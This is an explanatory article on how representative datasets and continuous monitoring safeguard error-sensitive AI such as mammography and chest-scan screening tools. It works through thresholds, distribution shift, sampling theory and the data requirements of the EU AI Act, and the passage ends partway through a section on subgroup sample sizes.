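# Representative training data and continuous monitoring as safeguards for AI in high-stakes settings

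## What error-sensitive AI is and how the two safeguards are meant to work

An error-sensitive AI system is one whose individual mistakes can cause serious harm that is hard to undo, so good average accuracy is not enough. Examples include programs that read medical scans, warn hospital staff that a patient's condition is worsening or steer a car, but not programs that recommend films. Most such systems learn their behaviour from examples, and nobody can check that behaviour case by case before release. Developers and regulators therefore rely on two safeguards. Representative data means that the examples used to build and test the system should resemble the cases it will be used on. Continuous monitoring means that someone keeps measuring the system's performance after release and acts when it drops. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators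 align their approaches, asks for both among the ten principles of its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025).

### What makes a system error-sensitive

How error-sensitive a use of AI is depends partly on how severe the harm from a mistake could be. A missed tumour can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to a second appointment and some weeks of worry. Reversibility matters separately, because people have room to learn from a harm they can easily undo. Under *Article 7* of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, the European Commission must consider both severity and reversibility when deciding whether to add new uses to the list of high-risk systems. It must also consider how many people the harm could reach and whether a human can override the system. Under the Act, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as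 easily reversible.

Error sensitivity also depends on how many decisions the system makes before anyone notices a fault. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, formalized this in an essay on the opposite case, *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the long-run average counts. If ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, and k is the number of decisions made before developers can retrain the system on what happened, a faulty system can do damage of about ρk before retraining. When ρk is small relative to everything at stake, a change in the inputs does little total harm, because retraining corrects the system after a period of poor performance. Error-sensitive systems fail this condition, either because ρ is large (for example, one wrong manoeuvre at speed) or because smaller errors accumulate over a large k.

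How long a fault stays hidden depends heavily on the people and checks around the system. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) notes that whether a given measured performance is acceptable depends on how serious the condition is, whether a later step in the workflow can catch an error, and whether an output triggers an action without a clinician's review. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that when radiologists stop reporting the films that the AI classifies as normal, hospitals lose both that later step and the discrepancy audits that used to reveal errors. The article proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of those films, since staff report few adverse events involving medical devices and waiting for such reports would probably not be enough.

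### Data, labels and a running example

Developers divide their examples into training, validation and testing data, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* gives the legal definitions. They use training data to fit the model's learnable parameters, the numbers adjusted during learning. They use validation data to evaluate the trained model and tune the settings that learning doesn't adjust, partly to stop the model from memorising its examples. They use testing data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before release. IMDRF warns that the word "validation" can cause confusion because in medical device regulation it means objective evidence that a product consistently fulfils the requirements of its intended use. A "validated" model may therefore be one that a developer has tuned or one that has passed a clinical evaluation.

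The test's value depends on keeping the test data independent of the training data. IMDRF wants developers to check whether the two sets share patients, sites or methods of data collection. If different scans of the same patient appear in both sets, the model may score well by picking up features peculiar to that patient.

Each example carries a label, the answer recorded as correct. Against the labels one can count two sorts of success. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects; specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Take a tool that screens 50,000 scans a year for a disease present in 1% of them, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A year's work looks like this:

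| | Tool flags the scan | Tool clears the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 450 | 50 (missed) | 500 |
| Disease absent | 2,475 (false alarms) | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| Total | 2,925 | 47,075 | 50,000 |

The tool classifies about 95% of the scans correctly. A program that cleared every scan would be correct for about 99% of them but miss all 500 patients with the disease, so overall accuracy is close to useless for judging a tool that detects a rare disease. Only 15% of the patients the tool flags (450 of 2,925) are ill.

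Even sensitivity depends on what counts as a true case. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on the screening images of 115,973 women from Britain's National Health Service. Sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers found over the following 39 months. Specificity was about 94% under both definitions. The first human reader of the same images had a sensitivity of 43.7% on the longer count, so the lower figure doesn't show that the software performed poorly. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible yet when the images were taken.

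### How costs move the threshold

A screening tool of this kind gives each scan a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. One model can therefore run at many combinations of sensitivity and specificity, called operating points, and somebody has to choose one.

If the score p is the true probability of disease, the choice follows from the costs. Flagging a scan risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) times C_FP, the cost of a false alarm. Clearing it risks a miss, at an expected cost of p times C_FN, the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper option when

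$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this approach to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If both errors are weighted equally, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, as in some of the worked cases in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), the threshold drops to 1/6, or about 17%. The rule can also raise the threshold. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which deals with donor kidneys, the more serious mistake is to keep an organ in the normal allocation sequence when it should have left. If that mistake is weighted twice as heavily as its opposite, the model keeps the kidney in sequence only when it estimates at least a two-thirds probability that this is correct.

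Correct decisions can have costs too, such as the price and side effects of treatment. The formula still holds if C_FP and C_FN stand for the extra cost of each mistake compared with the right decision for the same patient. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives the threshold from all four outcomes for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke. As the assumed probability of stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218.

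If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, using the screening tool at its current threshold is worse than flagging nobody. With a false alarm counted as one unit of harm and a miss as five, the tool's errors total 2,475 + 250 = 2,725 units a year, compared with 500 × 5 = 2,500 for flagging nobody. The tool is better only if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 94% and cut specificity to 92%, the tool would catch 20 more patients a year but add 1,485 false alarms, about 74 for each extra patient found. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on the value of early treatment and the burden of needless recalls, which data about the model cannot determine.

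The formula also assumes that scores are calibrated, so that about 17% of scans scored 0.17 show disease. Many models are not well calibrated, and Kelly and colleagues say this is true of theirs. A developer can avoid the problem by trying many thresholds on validation data and keeping the one with the lowest weighted total of errors. In live operation, Kelly and colleagues based the threshold on clinic capacity, aiming for the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader.

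### Three kinds of distribution shift

All these figures describe the data they were calculated from. A distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data that the system now receives. The usual classification, as in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), groups shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the inputs, X, and the correct answer, Y, has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, while P(Y|X), the chance of disease given a certain input, stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. Real models learn the relation between input and disease well where they have many training examples and badly where they have few, so the shift does harm when it brings more cases of the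 kind that were rare in training. It would not affect the predictions of a model that had learned the relation perfectly.

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y), while the disease looks the same in those who have it. Suppose the prevalence in the running example doubles to 2%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the tool now misses 100 patients a year instead of 50, and 27% of flagged patients are ill, up from 15%. The scores also become too low. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease roughly double for every scan, so a scan with a score of 10% now has a true probability of about 18%. If a missed case is counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, that scan should be flagged, but the tool clears it.

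In concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. For example, Butler and colleagues recount how the official definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. The same measurements could qualify as sepsis under the old criteria but not the new ones, and a model trained on the old records would keep applying the old criteria.

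Real changes seldom fit one category, and Butler and colleagues consider mixtures the norm in healthcare. A new scanner changes how an illness appears in the image, so the inputs and their meaning both change, even though the patients and their illnesses do not. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a mammography model on makes of scanner not used in its development. The model could still rank diseased cases above healthy ones, but its scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. On one make, sensitivity plus specificity minus one (a common summary measure, ideally 1) was only 0.295. Realigning the scores raised it to 0.651 without retraining.

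The numbers alone may not show which change has occurred. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service whose records show users becoming less active. The users may be losing interest, or a fault in the data pipeline may have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. Retraining may suit the first case, but the second requires repairing the pipeline.

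### Why the safeguards come as a pair

An engineer who writes a rule by hand can defend it for untested inputs by reasoning about the rule. Engineers usually can't reason about a learned model well enough to do this, so the case for trusting it rests on its test results, which apply to new patients only to the extent that they resemble the patients in the test. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* concludes that clinical performance depends on both the algorithm and the institution using it. Institutions can differ considerably in their equipment and how they set it up. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of the machines in the UK screening programme, and found that software versions, processing settings and dose levels varied. It did not measure the effect on any AI product, but it cautions that training images are likely to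 be older than the equipment now in use.

Representative data support a claim about conditions at the time of collection. Extending the claim to next year assumes that those conditions will hold, and monitoring tests that assumption. IMDRF points out that a model's outputs can become steadily less accurate even though the model itself has not changed. How often this happens is uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but adds that this is not an estimate for pathology tools. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, treats this drift as only part of the reason to monitor. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens when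 people start to use a system.

The British mammography study encountered some of this. Kelly and colleagues set their thresholds on images from around 2016 and, in late 2023, began a silent trial at two London services, running the system on live cases without letting it influence any decision. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The system separated cancers from healthy scans as well as before, but its threshold was out of date. A new threshold lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. The team attributes the mismatch to newer machines, a change in the human readers' habits and a different mix of patients. They had to rely on recall rates because nobody yet knew which of the cleared women would turn out to have cancer.

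Monitoring also misses failures that its metrics don't capture. Suppose 4% of the scans in the running example come from a distinct subgroup, such as patients at a clinic with an unusual machine. That is 2,000 scans a year and, at the same prevalence, 20 diseased patients, of whom the tool should find 18. If its sensitivity in this subgroup falls to 60%, it finds 12. It still finds 432 of the other 480 diseased patients, so overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 88.8% (444 out of 500).

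On a dashboard, this appears as a drop of 1.2 percentage points, or 56 misses instead of the usual 50. Chance alone moves the yearly count by about seven in either direction (one standard deviation), so nobody would have reason to look further. But the risk of a miss has quadrupled for patients in the subgroup. Tracking them separately would show eight misses instead of two, a result that chance would produce in about four years out of 10,000. Smaller declines in a group of this size are much harder to distinguish from chance. In the British study, for example, there were 21 cancers among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity. The AI's sensitivity for this subgroup was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, a difference of one cancer.

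## Defining what the data must represent

A developer has to settle a system's conditions of use before judging any dataset. These are the people, places, equipment and circumstances for which a regulator or hospital approves the system. Engineers who work on cars and aircraft call them the operational design domain. The target population is all the cases the system will be used on under those conditions. For example, the data should include scans from a clinic with an unusual machine only if someone will use the system there.

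The same data can represent one target population well and another badly. Suppose the developer of the screening tool tests it on patients whom doctors referred because of symptoms, 10% of whom have the disease. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in screening, two-thirds of the patients it flags have the disease, compared with 15% in the screening programme. Its sensitivity may also be lower in the screening programme, since tumours that cause symptoms tend to be larger and easier to see.

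### Writing down the conditions of use

For the running example, suppose that the scans are chest scans and the disease is lung cancer. The conditions of use might then look like this:

| Element | Conditions of use | Consequence for the data |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People aged 55 to 74 who smoke or used to smoke and have no symptoms | Scans must come from screening, since referred patients differ |
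| Sites | Four hospitals and one small clinic | All five must contribute, though the clinic makes only 4% of the scans |
| Equipment | Named scanner models, software versions and dose settings | Every combination in use must appear, including the clinic's machine |
| Season | The whole year | Winter scans must appear, because chest infections can leave shadows that resemble tumours |
| User | A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the tool's output | Tests must cover the radiologist and tool together as well as the tool alone |
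| Excluded cases | People with earlier lung surgery; scans blurred by movement | The developer must count these cases, and the hospital must keep them away from the tool |

Each entry has to be precise enough for a staff member or a program to decide whether a given scan fits it. "Blurred by movement" is too vague without a defined limit on blur.

Exclusions need particular care because they can make a system look better in testing than it will be in use. A developer who removes blurred scans from the test data will usually get better results, but those results hold only at hospitals that also remove blurred scans. If 5% of 50,000 scans a year are too blurred, radiologists have to read 2,500 without the tool. If those scans reach the tool anyway, its outputs for them will be untested.

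Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, propose that a dataset's documentation should start with its purpose, its target population and the intended use of the AI system. It should then describe the sampling method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. After that, they ask whether the data are representative, or "good enough", for the stated purpose. They advise against general claims that a dataset is representative.

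### What "representative" can mean

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how writers used the phrase "representative sample" and found six meanings. Some writers used it to praise their data without evidence. Others meant that no selective force had influenced which cases got in, or that the sample was a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. Others meant that the sample consisted of typical or ideal cases, or that it covered the population, with at least one case from every relevant part. Still others used the phrase as a placeholder and then described their sampling method. Kruskal and Mosteller recommended this last use.

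These meanings lead to quite different sets of chest scans. A miniature of 5,000 scans would contain about 50 cancers, two of them from the small clinic. A dataset built for coverage might contain 20 cancers from the clinic, all the cancers it sees in a year. A collection of textbook tumours would be representative in the sense of typical, but it would make a poor test because a tool is more likely to fail on unusual tumours.

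AI researchers use "representative" just as loosely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. The implied meaning was coverage in 61% of the papers and miniature in 14%, and some papers used several meanings. In 9%, the authors simply asserted that their data were representative.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would rather use concepts that people can measure. A proportional sample, which they call a reflection, should have the same distribution as the target population. One measure of the mismatch is the earth mover's distance, which treats the two distributions as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one into the other. For a coverage sample, they suggest measures of diversity such as the entropy

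$$C = -\sum_i s_i \log s_i,$$

where s_i is the share of the sample that belongs to group i. Entropy rises as the groups become more equal in size. If 4% of the scans come from the clinic and 96% from the hospitals, it is 0.17, and with equal shares it reaches its maximum of 0.69. It takes account only of groups that somebody has thought to define.

No sample can match its population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the ideal of such a match back to the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær compared a sample with a small barrel whose contents match those of a large one. They call this ideal universal representativeness and consider it impossible, because nobody can check every variable and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. With five sites, four seasons,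 four age bands, two sexes and three levels of smoking, the chest scans already fall into 480 combinations, and a full year's scans contain 500 cancers, an average of about one per combination.

According to Chasalow and Levy, Jerzy Neyman avoided this problem in 1934 by applying the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. Under the theory that grew out of his work, a statistician may deliberately take more cases from a small group than its share of the population. As long as the chance of selecting each case is known, weights can restore the true proportions.

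### Proportional and coverage samples compared

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the two kinds of sample on US Census Bureau survey data from 2018. They used linear regression on records from 195,665 Californians to predict income (on a logarithmic scale) from nine characteristics, such as age, education, sex, race and hours worked. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the records for testing, then trained one model on all the rest and others on samples a fifth that size.

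For the proportional sample, the researchers divided people into 54 groups by age, sex and race and drew from each group at random in proportion to its size. They built coverage samples in two ways. Density sampling gives people with unusual combinations of characteristics a higher chance of selection. A determinantal point process is more likely to select sets of people who differ from one another. They then compared predictions for White people, who made up 62.2% of the California data, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. The parity gap measures how much the predicted incomes depend on group membership, and the equalized-odds gap measures this after allowing for differences in actual income. Lower numbers are better in every column.

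| Training data | Mean squared error | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training records | 0.7912 | 0.2286 | 0.0016 |
| Proportional sample | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 0.0017 |
| Coverage, density sampling | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 0.0010 |
| Coverage, determinantal point process | 0.7989 | 0.2144 | 0.0015 |

The proportional sample had a fifth of the records but did almost as well as the full data. Density sampling raised the average error by about 5% but shrank both gaps considerably. It helped most when the researchers applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The model trained on the density sample was more accurate in 41 of these 50 places, and its error was 4% lower on average. Training on Massachusetts instead of California gave a similar pattern.

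This trade-off may be smaller in medical imaging. A linear regression has so few parameters that fitting unusual people better usually means fitting the majority worse, but a large neural network has more parameters with which to fit both. The parity gap also matters less in medicine, because disease rates can differ between groups and a good tool should reflect that. Coverage sampling doesn't always help minorities. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite earlier work in which sampling for visual diversity failed to improve the balance of men and women in a set of images, which they say happens when the algorithm can't distinguish the groups visually.

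### Which sample suits which purpose

Coverage usually matters most for training, because a model learns little about cases that are rare in its training data. But oversampling rare cases distorts the model's scores, just as label shift does. If the developer raises the share of cancers in the training data from 1% to 10%, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 8%. To correct the scores, the developer needs to know how common the disease is in the target population, and so still needs proportional data even when training on a coverage sample.

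Tests of individual subgroups also need coverage, since two cancers from the clinic are too few to show whether the tool works there. How many would be enough needs a separate calculation. To estimate performance in the field, the developer needs either a proportional sample or a coverage sample with the right weights. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that sensitivity is 60% at the clinic and 90% elsewhere, and that half of the cancers in the test set come from the clinic. The unweighted sensitivity is 75%, whereas weighting the clinic at its real share of 4% gives the programme's overall figure of 88.8%. The developer should report the weighted figure along with the two separate ones.

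### When nobody knows the population's distribution

Comparing a sample with its target population requires knowing what the population looks like, and often nobody does. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard accept that this makes guarantees of representativeness practically impossible, especially when many attributes interact. They point out that it is easier to dismiss a sample as unrepresentative than to prove it representative, because one serious mismatch is enough to dismiss it, while even a long list of matches can't rule out a mismatch on a variable that nobody compared.

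The objection rules out guarantees, but a hospital still has useful evidence. It can usually list every scan it made last year, with the patient's age and sex, the machine and the date. Comparing a developer's dataset with that list requires no diagnoses and can reveal obvious gaps in an afternoon. The comparison can't show whether the dataset matches the hospital's patients on features that nobody recorded, or whether it will match next year's patients.

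A match on recorded variables is informative only if those variables are closely related to the ones that matter. Chasalow and Levy repeat a classroom example of estimating the average length of people's right arms by selecting people whose left arms are of average length, which works because the two lengths are highly correlated. Age and sex are much weaker guides to whether a tumour will be hard to see. Random selection gives a better reason to expect a match on variables that nobody can check, as the statistician Margaret Hogg argued in the early debates over sampling. A hospital that draws its test scans at random from its full list has a stronger case that they are representative than a developer who shows that the ages and sexes match. A random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, but drawing separately within each site and age band reduces that risk.

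Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also recommend evaluating a system on several datasets and on data from actual use. Where the risks are high, they suggest a silent trial first, which tests the system on the patients who arrive, even if no one has described their distribution.

### Why size does not cure selection

Developers sometimes answer doubts about how their data were selected by pointing to the size of the dataset. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows exactly how much size can help in estimating an average, such as an error rate.

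Let N be the number of cases in the target population. For each case, let G be the quantity of interest, for example 1 if the tool raises a false alarm and 0 if it doesn't. Let R be 1 if the case is in the dataset and 0 otherwise. Write E for the average over all N cases. The sampled fraction f is then E(R), and the average of G within the dataset is E(RG)/E(R). Subtracting the true average gives the error:

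$$\frac{E(RG)}{E(R)} - E(G) = \frac{E(RG) - E(R)E(G)}{E(R)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}.$$

A covariance is the correlation ρ between two variables multiplied by their standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). With σ for the standard deviation of G, the error becomes

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded values are correct. The correlation ρ measures selection and is zero if cases with false alarms are as likely to enter the dataset as other cases. The middle term depends on the fraction of the population in the dataset, so the number of cases matters only relative to the population size N.

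In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and the average of ρ² is 1/(N−1). For the 231 million people eligible to vote in the United States in 2016, the typical size of ρ would be about 0.00005. Other ways of collecting data rarely produce a ρ that small. Meng used a large online survey and the election result to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that plan to the survey.

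Even a correlation this small can make a very large sample far less accurate than a random sample of the same size. Meng supposed that all the polls taken before the election had together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With ρ at −0.005, their combined estimate would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400 people. The margin of error would be about five percentage points, not the 0.06 points calculated for a random sample of 2.3 million. A small difference in response rates is enough to cause this. If the race were tied, about 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else would have answered, putting Trump's share among respondents at 47.5% instead of 50%.

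The running example shows this effect. Each year the tool processes 49,500 healthy scans and raises a false alarm on 5% of them, so σ is about 0.22. Suppose the developer's dataset holds a fifth of these scans, or 9,900, and ρ is −0.05 because archive staff tended to discard poor images, which cause more false alarms. The error is −0.05 × 2 × 0.22, or about −2.2 percentage points. The developer measures a false alarm rate of 2.8%, so the hospital plans for about 1,400 false alarms a year but gets 2,475. The 9,900 scans give an estimate of the false alarm rate about as accurate as one from 100 scans chosen at random.

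Nobody can estimate ρ from the dataset alone, because R equals 1 for every case in it. Meng could calculate it only because the election result was known. A hospital can get similar information by following up a random sample of its own cases. Weighting the data may reduce ρ, but Meng argues that weights are rarely accurate enough to lower it to the level of a random sample, and uneven weights increase the error in other ways.

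Large datasets help when they contain nearly the whole population. Meng compares a 1% survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times that of the survey. If they cover only half of the population, the factor drops to about 13. A hospital that can evaluate almost all of its scans is therefore in a much stronger position than a company that has more scans but only a small share of those from each of many hospitals.

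The identity applies to averages estimated from test data, not to how well a model will learn from a selected training set. More training data may well produce a better model, but a large test set selected in an unknown way can make a developer confident in an inaccurate estimate.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of the data

For high-risk systems, *Article 10* of the AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text of 27 July 2026) requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. They must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting as far as the intended purpose requires. Developers must document where the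 data came from and what they assume the data measure and represent. They must also look for biases and for gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left these central demands in place. It moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to check for bias from Article 10 into a new Article 4a. To check whether a dataset covers an ethnic group, a developer needs data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. Article 4a permits the use of such data for high-risk systems where it is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. It imposes conditions on security and access, and the developer must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The amendment also extends the permission to organisations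 that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models.

The same amendment postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that need outside assessment under other EU laws. It largely does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU plans to add corresponding requirements to the laws for those sectors.

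The Act does not define "sufficiently representative". It doesn't specify which variables in the data must match the population, how large a mismatch is allowed, or whether the sample should be proportional or designed for coverage. The reference to groups of people suggests coverage, while the reference to the setting of use could support either. Article 10 allows developers to meet the criteria through a combination of datasets, which seems to permit the arrangement described above, with a coverage sample for training and a proportional or weighted one for estimating performance. A developer who has written down the conditions of use can at least explain what uses the data are sufficient for.

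### What standards and other guidance add

European standards bodies are supposed to fill in some of this detail. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Work on the dataset standard, prEN 18284, began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* describes the standard's scope, which includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

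James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for the draft, outlined it as it stood in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). It had chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, the release and maintenance of datasets, and their use in AI, including the "semantic independence" of testing data. Davenport explained that the group was not then standardising the rules on sensitive data because they grant a permission rather than impose a requirement, and because the committee lacked the knowledge to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The timetable was still subject to change in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

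The international series ISO/IEC 5259 deals with data quality more generally, and Europe is considering adopting it unchanged. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) provides a model of data quality, measures for it and guidance on reporting them. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but does not specify a detailed process, methods or metrics. An organisation could therefore have a sound quality process and still choose the wrong target population.

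Aviation guidance distinguishes the two meanings more explicitly. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of real inputs. One dataset can have both properties, but it would have to be very large, because at real frequencies only one chest scan in 2,500 shows cancer and comes from the small clinic.

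The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a more descriptive approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on the lifecycle of AI-enabled medical devices. In its nonbinding recommendations on data management, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how and where they collected their development and test data, how they cleaned and labelled them, and how they kept the two sets independent. Manufacturers should also explain how well the data represent the intended patients, including when the data come from countries where patients or medical practice may differ from those in the United States. These explanations would give a reviewer most of the information needed to compare a dataset with the written conditions of use, but the reviewer would still have to judge how much mismatch is acceptable.

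### Models with undisclosed training data

All of this assumes that the developer can examine the training data. But a company may build the screening tool on a general-purpose model from a supplier that doesn't disclose its training data. The company then can't say how many chest scans the data included, or which machines and patients they came from.

The European Union's amendments give such a company some help. If the company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. That duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models that become part of a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide, even for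 general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence. Neither provision expressly mentions access to the training data.

It is unclear how Article 10 applies to a company that builds a system on a general-purpose model trained by someone else. For systems developed without training an AI model, the article limits the data requirements to the testing data, but a general-purpose model is itself produced by training. On a strict reading, the company would have to ensure that data it has never seen meets the requirements. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying these parts of the Act, and they may resolve this.

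In practice the company can show representativeness only for the test set, so its argument depends more on that set. A developer who knows that the training data contain few scans from a certain machine can expect problems with those scans and check for them. Without that knowledge, the model could be weak on any subgroup, so the test set needs good coverage of all the written conditions of use, as well as weights for estimating overall performance.

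The test data's independence from the training data is also harder to establish, because the supplier may have trained the model on public scan collections that the company would like to use for testing. Recent scans from the hospital's own archive, which nobody has published or shared with the supplier, are a safer choice. The results apply only to the version tested, so the company has to repeat the test if the supplier replaces the model.

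## Deciding how many cases to collect, and of which kinds

A developer can work out from the written conditions of use which kinds of case to collect, but not how many of each. A training set is large enough when more cases would barely improve the model, and a test set is large enough when it measures performance precisely enough for someone to decide whether to use the tool. In the running example, the small clinic with the unusual machine supplies 4% of the scans and has 20 cancer cases a year, so getting enough cases from it is the hardest part of building both sets.

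### How a subgroup's errors fall as the training set grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a model's average loss (a measure of its error) on subgroup g:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the subgroup and n is the total from all groups. The term in n_g covers what the model can learn only from the subgroup, such as how healthy tissue looks on the clinic's machine. The term in n covers what it can learn from scans from any group, such as the usual shape of a tumour. The constant δ_g is the error that more data will not remove.

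Suppose the developer can collect a fixed number of training scans and wants the lowest average loss over all patients. If the groups differ only in size, each group's best share of the scans is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p+1). With p = 1, the clinic should supply √0.04/(√0.04 + √0.96), or 17% of the scans, about four times its 4% share of the population. With p = 0.5, it should supply 11%. Even a developer who cares only about the average should therefore oversample the clinic, because a model learns more from its first few hundred scans of one kind than from a few hundred more of a kind it has already seen thousands of times.

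Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online courses and census data on income. They kept the size of each training set constant and varied the shares of two groups. In the two image datasets, average loss changed little across a broad middle range of shares but rose sharply towards the extremes, for example when less than a fifth of the skin images came from patients aged 55 or over. The loss for each group varied much more. Giving a group's cases extra weight during training helped mainly when the group was very small, and helped less than a better mix of data.

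The fitted exponents differed widely. For the photographs, p was about 0.5 and the total number of photographs had almost no effect, so a group needed four times as many photographs of its own to halve its loss. For the online courses, p was about 0.1 and q about 0.6. Doubling one group's records shrank its own term by less than 10%, while doubling the whole dataset shrank the shared term by about a third.

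A developer can estimate the constants from a pilot sample, though not reliably. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to pilots of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the mix of two genres that would most help whichever genre had the higher loss. On average, this mix beat both equal and proportional shares. But across ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

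### When extra cases from a small group help

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) investigated why some groups gain much more than others from their own data. They gave partly trained models a final round of training, varying a subgroup's share of the data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether that round contained only older patients or none. On skin images, accuracy for images from one source was almost 10% lower when the round contained none of them. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the earlier training nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted the gain.

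A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers before classifying it. Alloula and colleagues compared these numbers between groups, separately for diseased and healthy cases, using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε and only the network's last layer changes, a new mix of groups can alter a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it alters overall accuracy. In their experiments, accuracy on groups with larger distances depended more on training cases from those groups.

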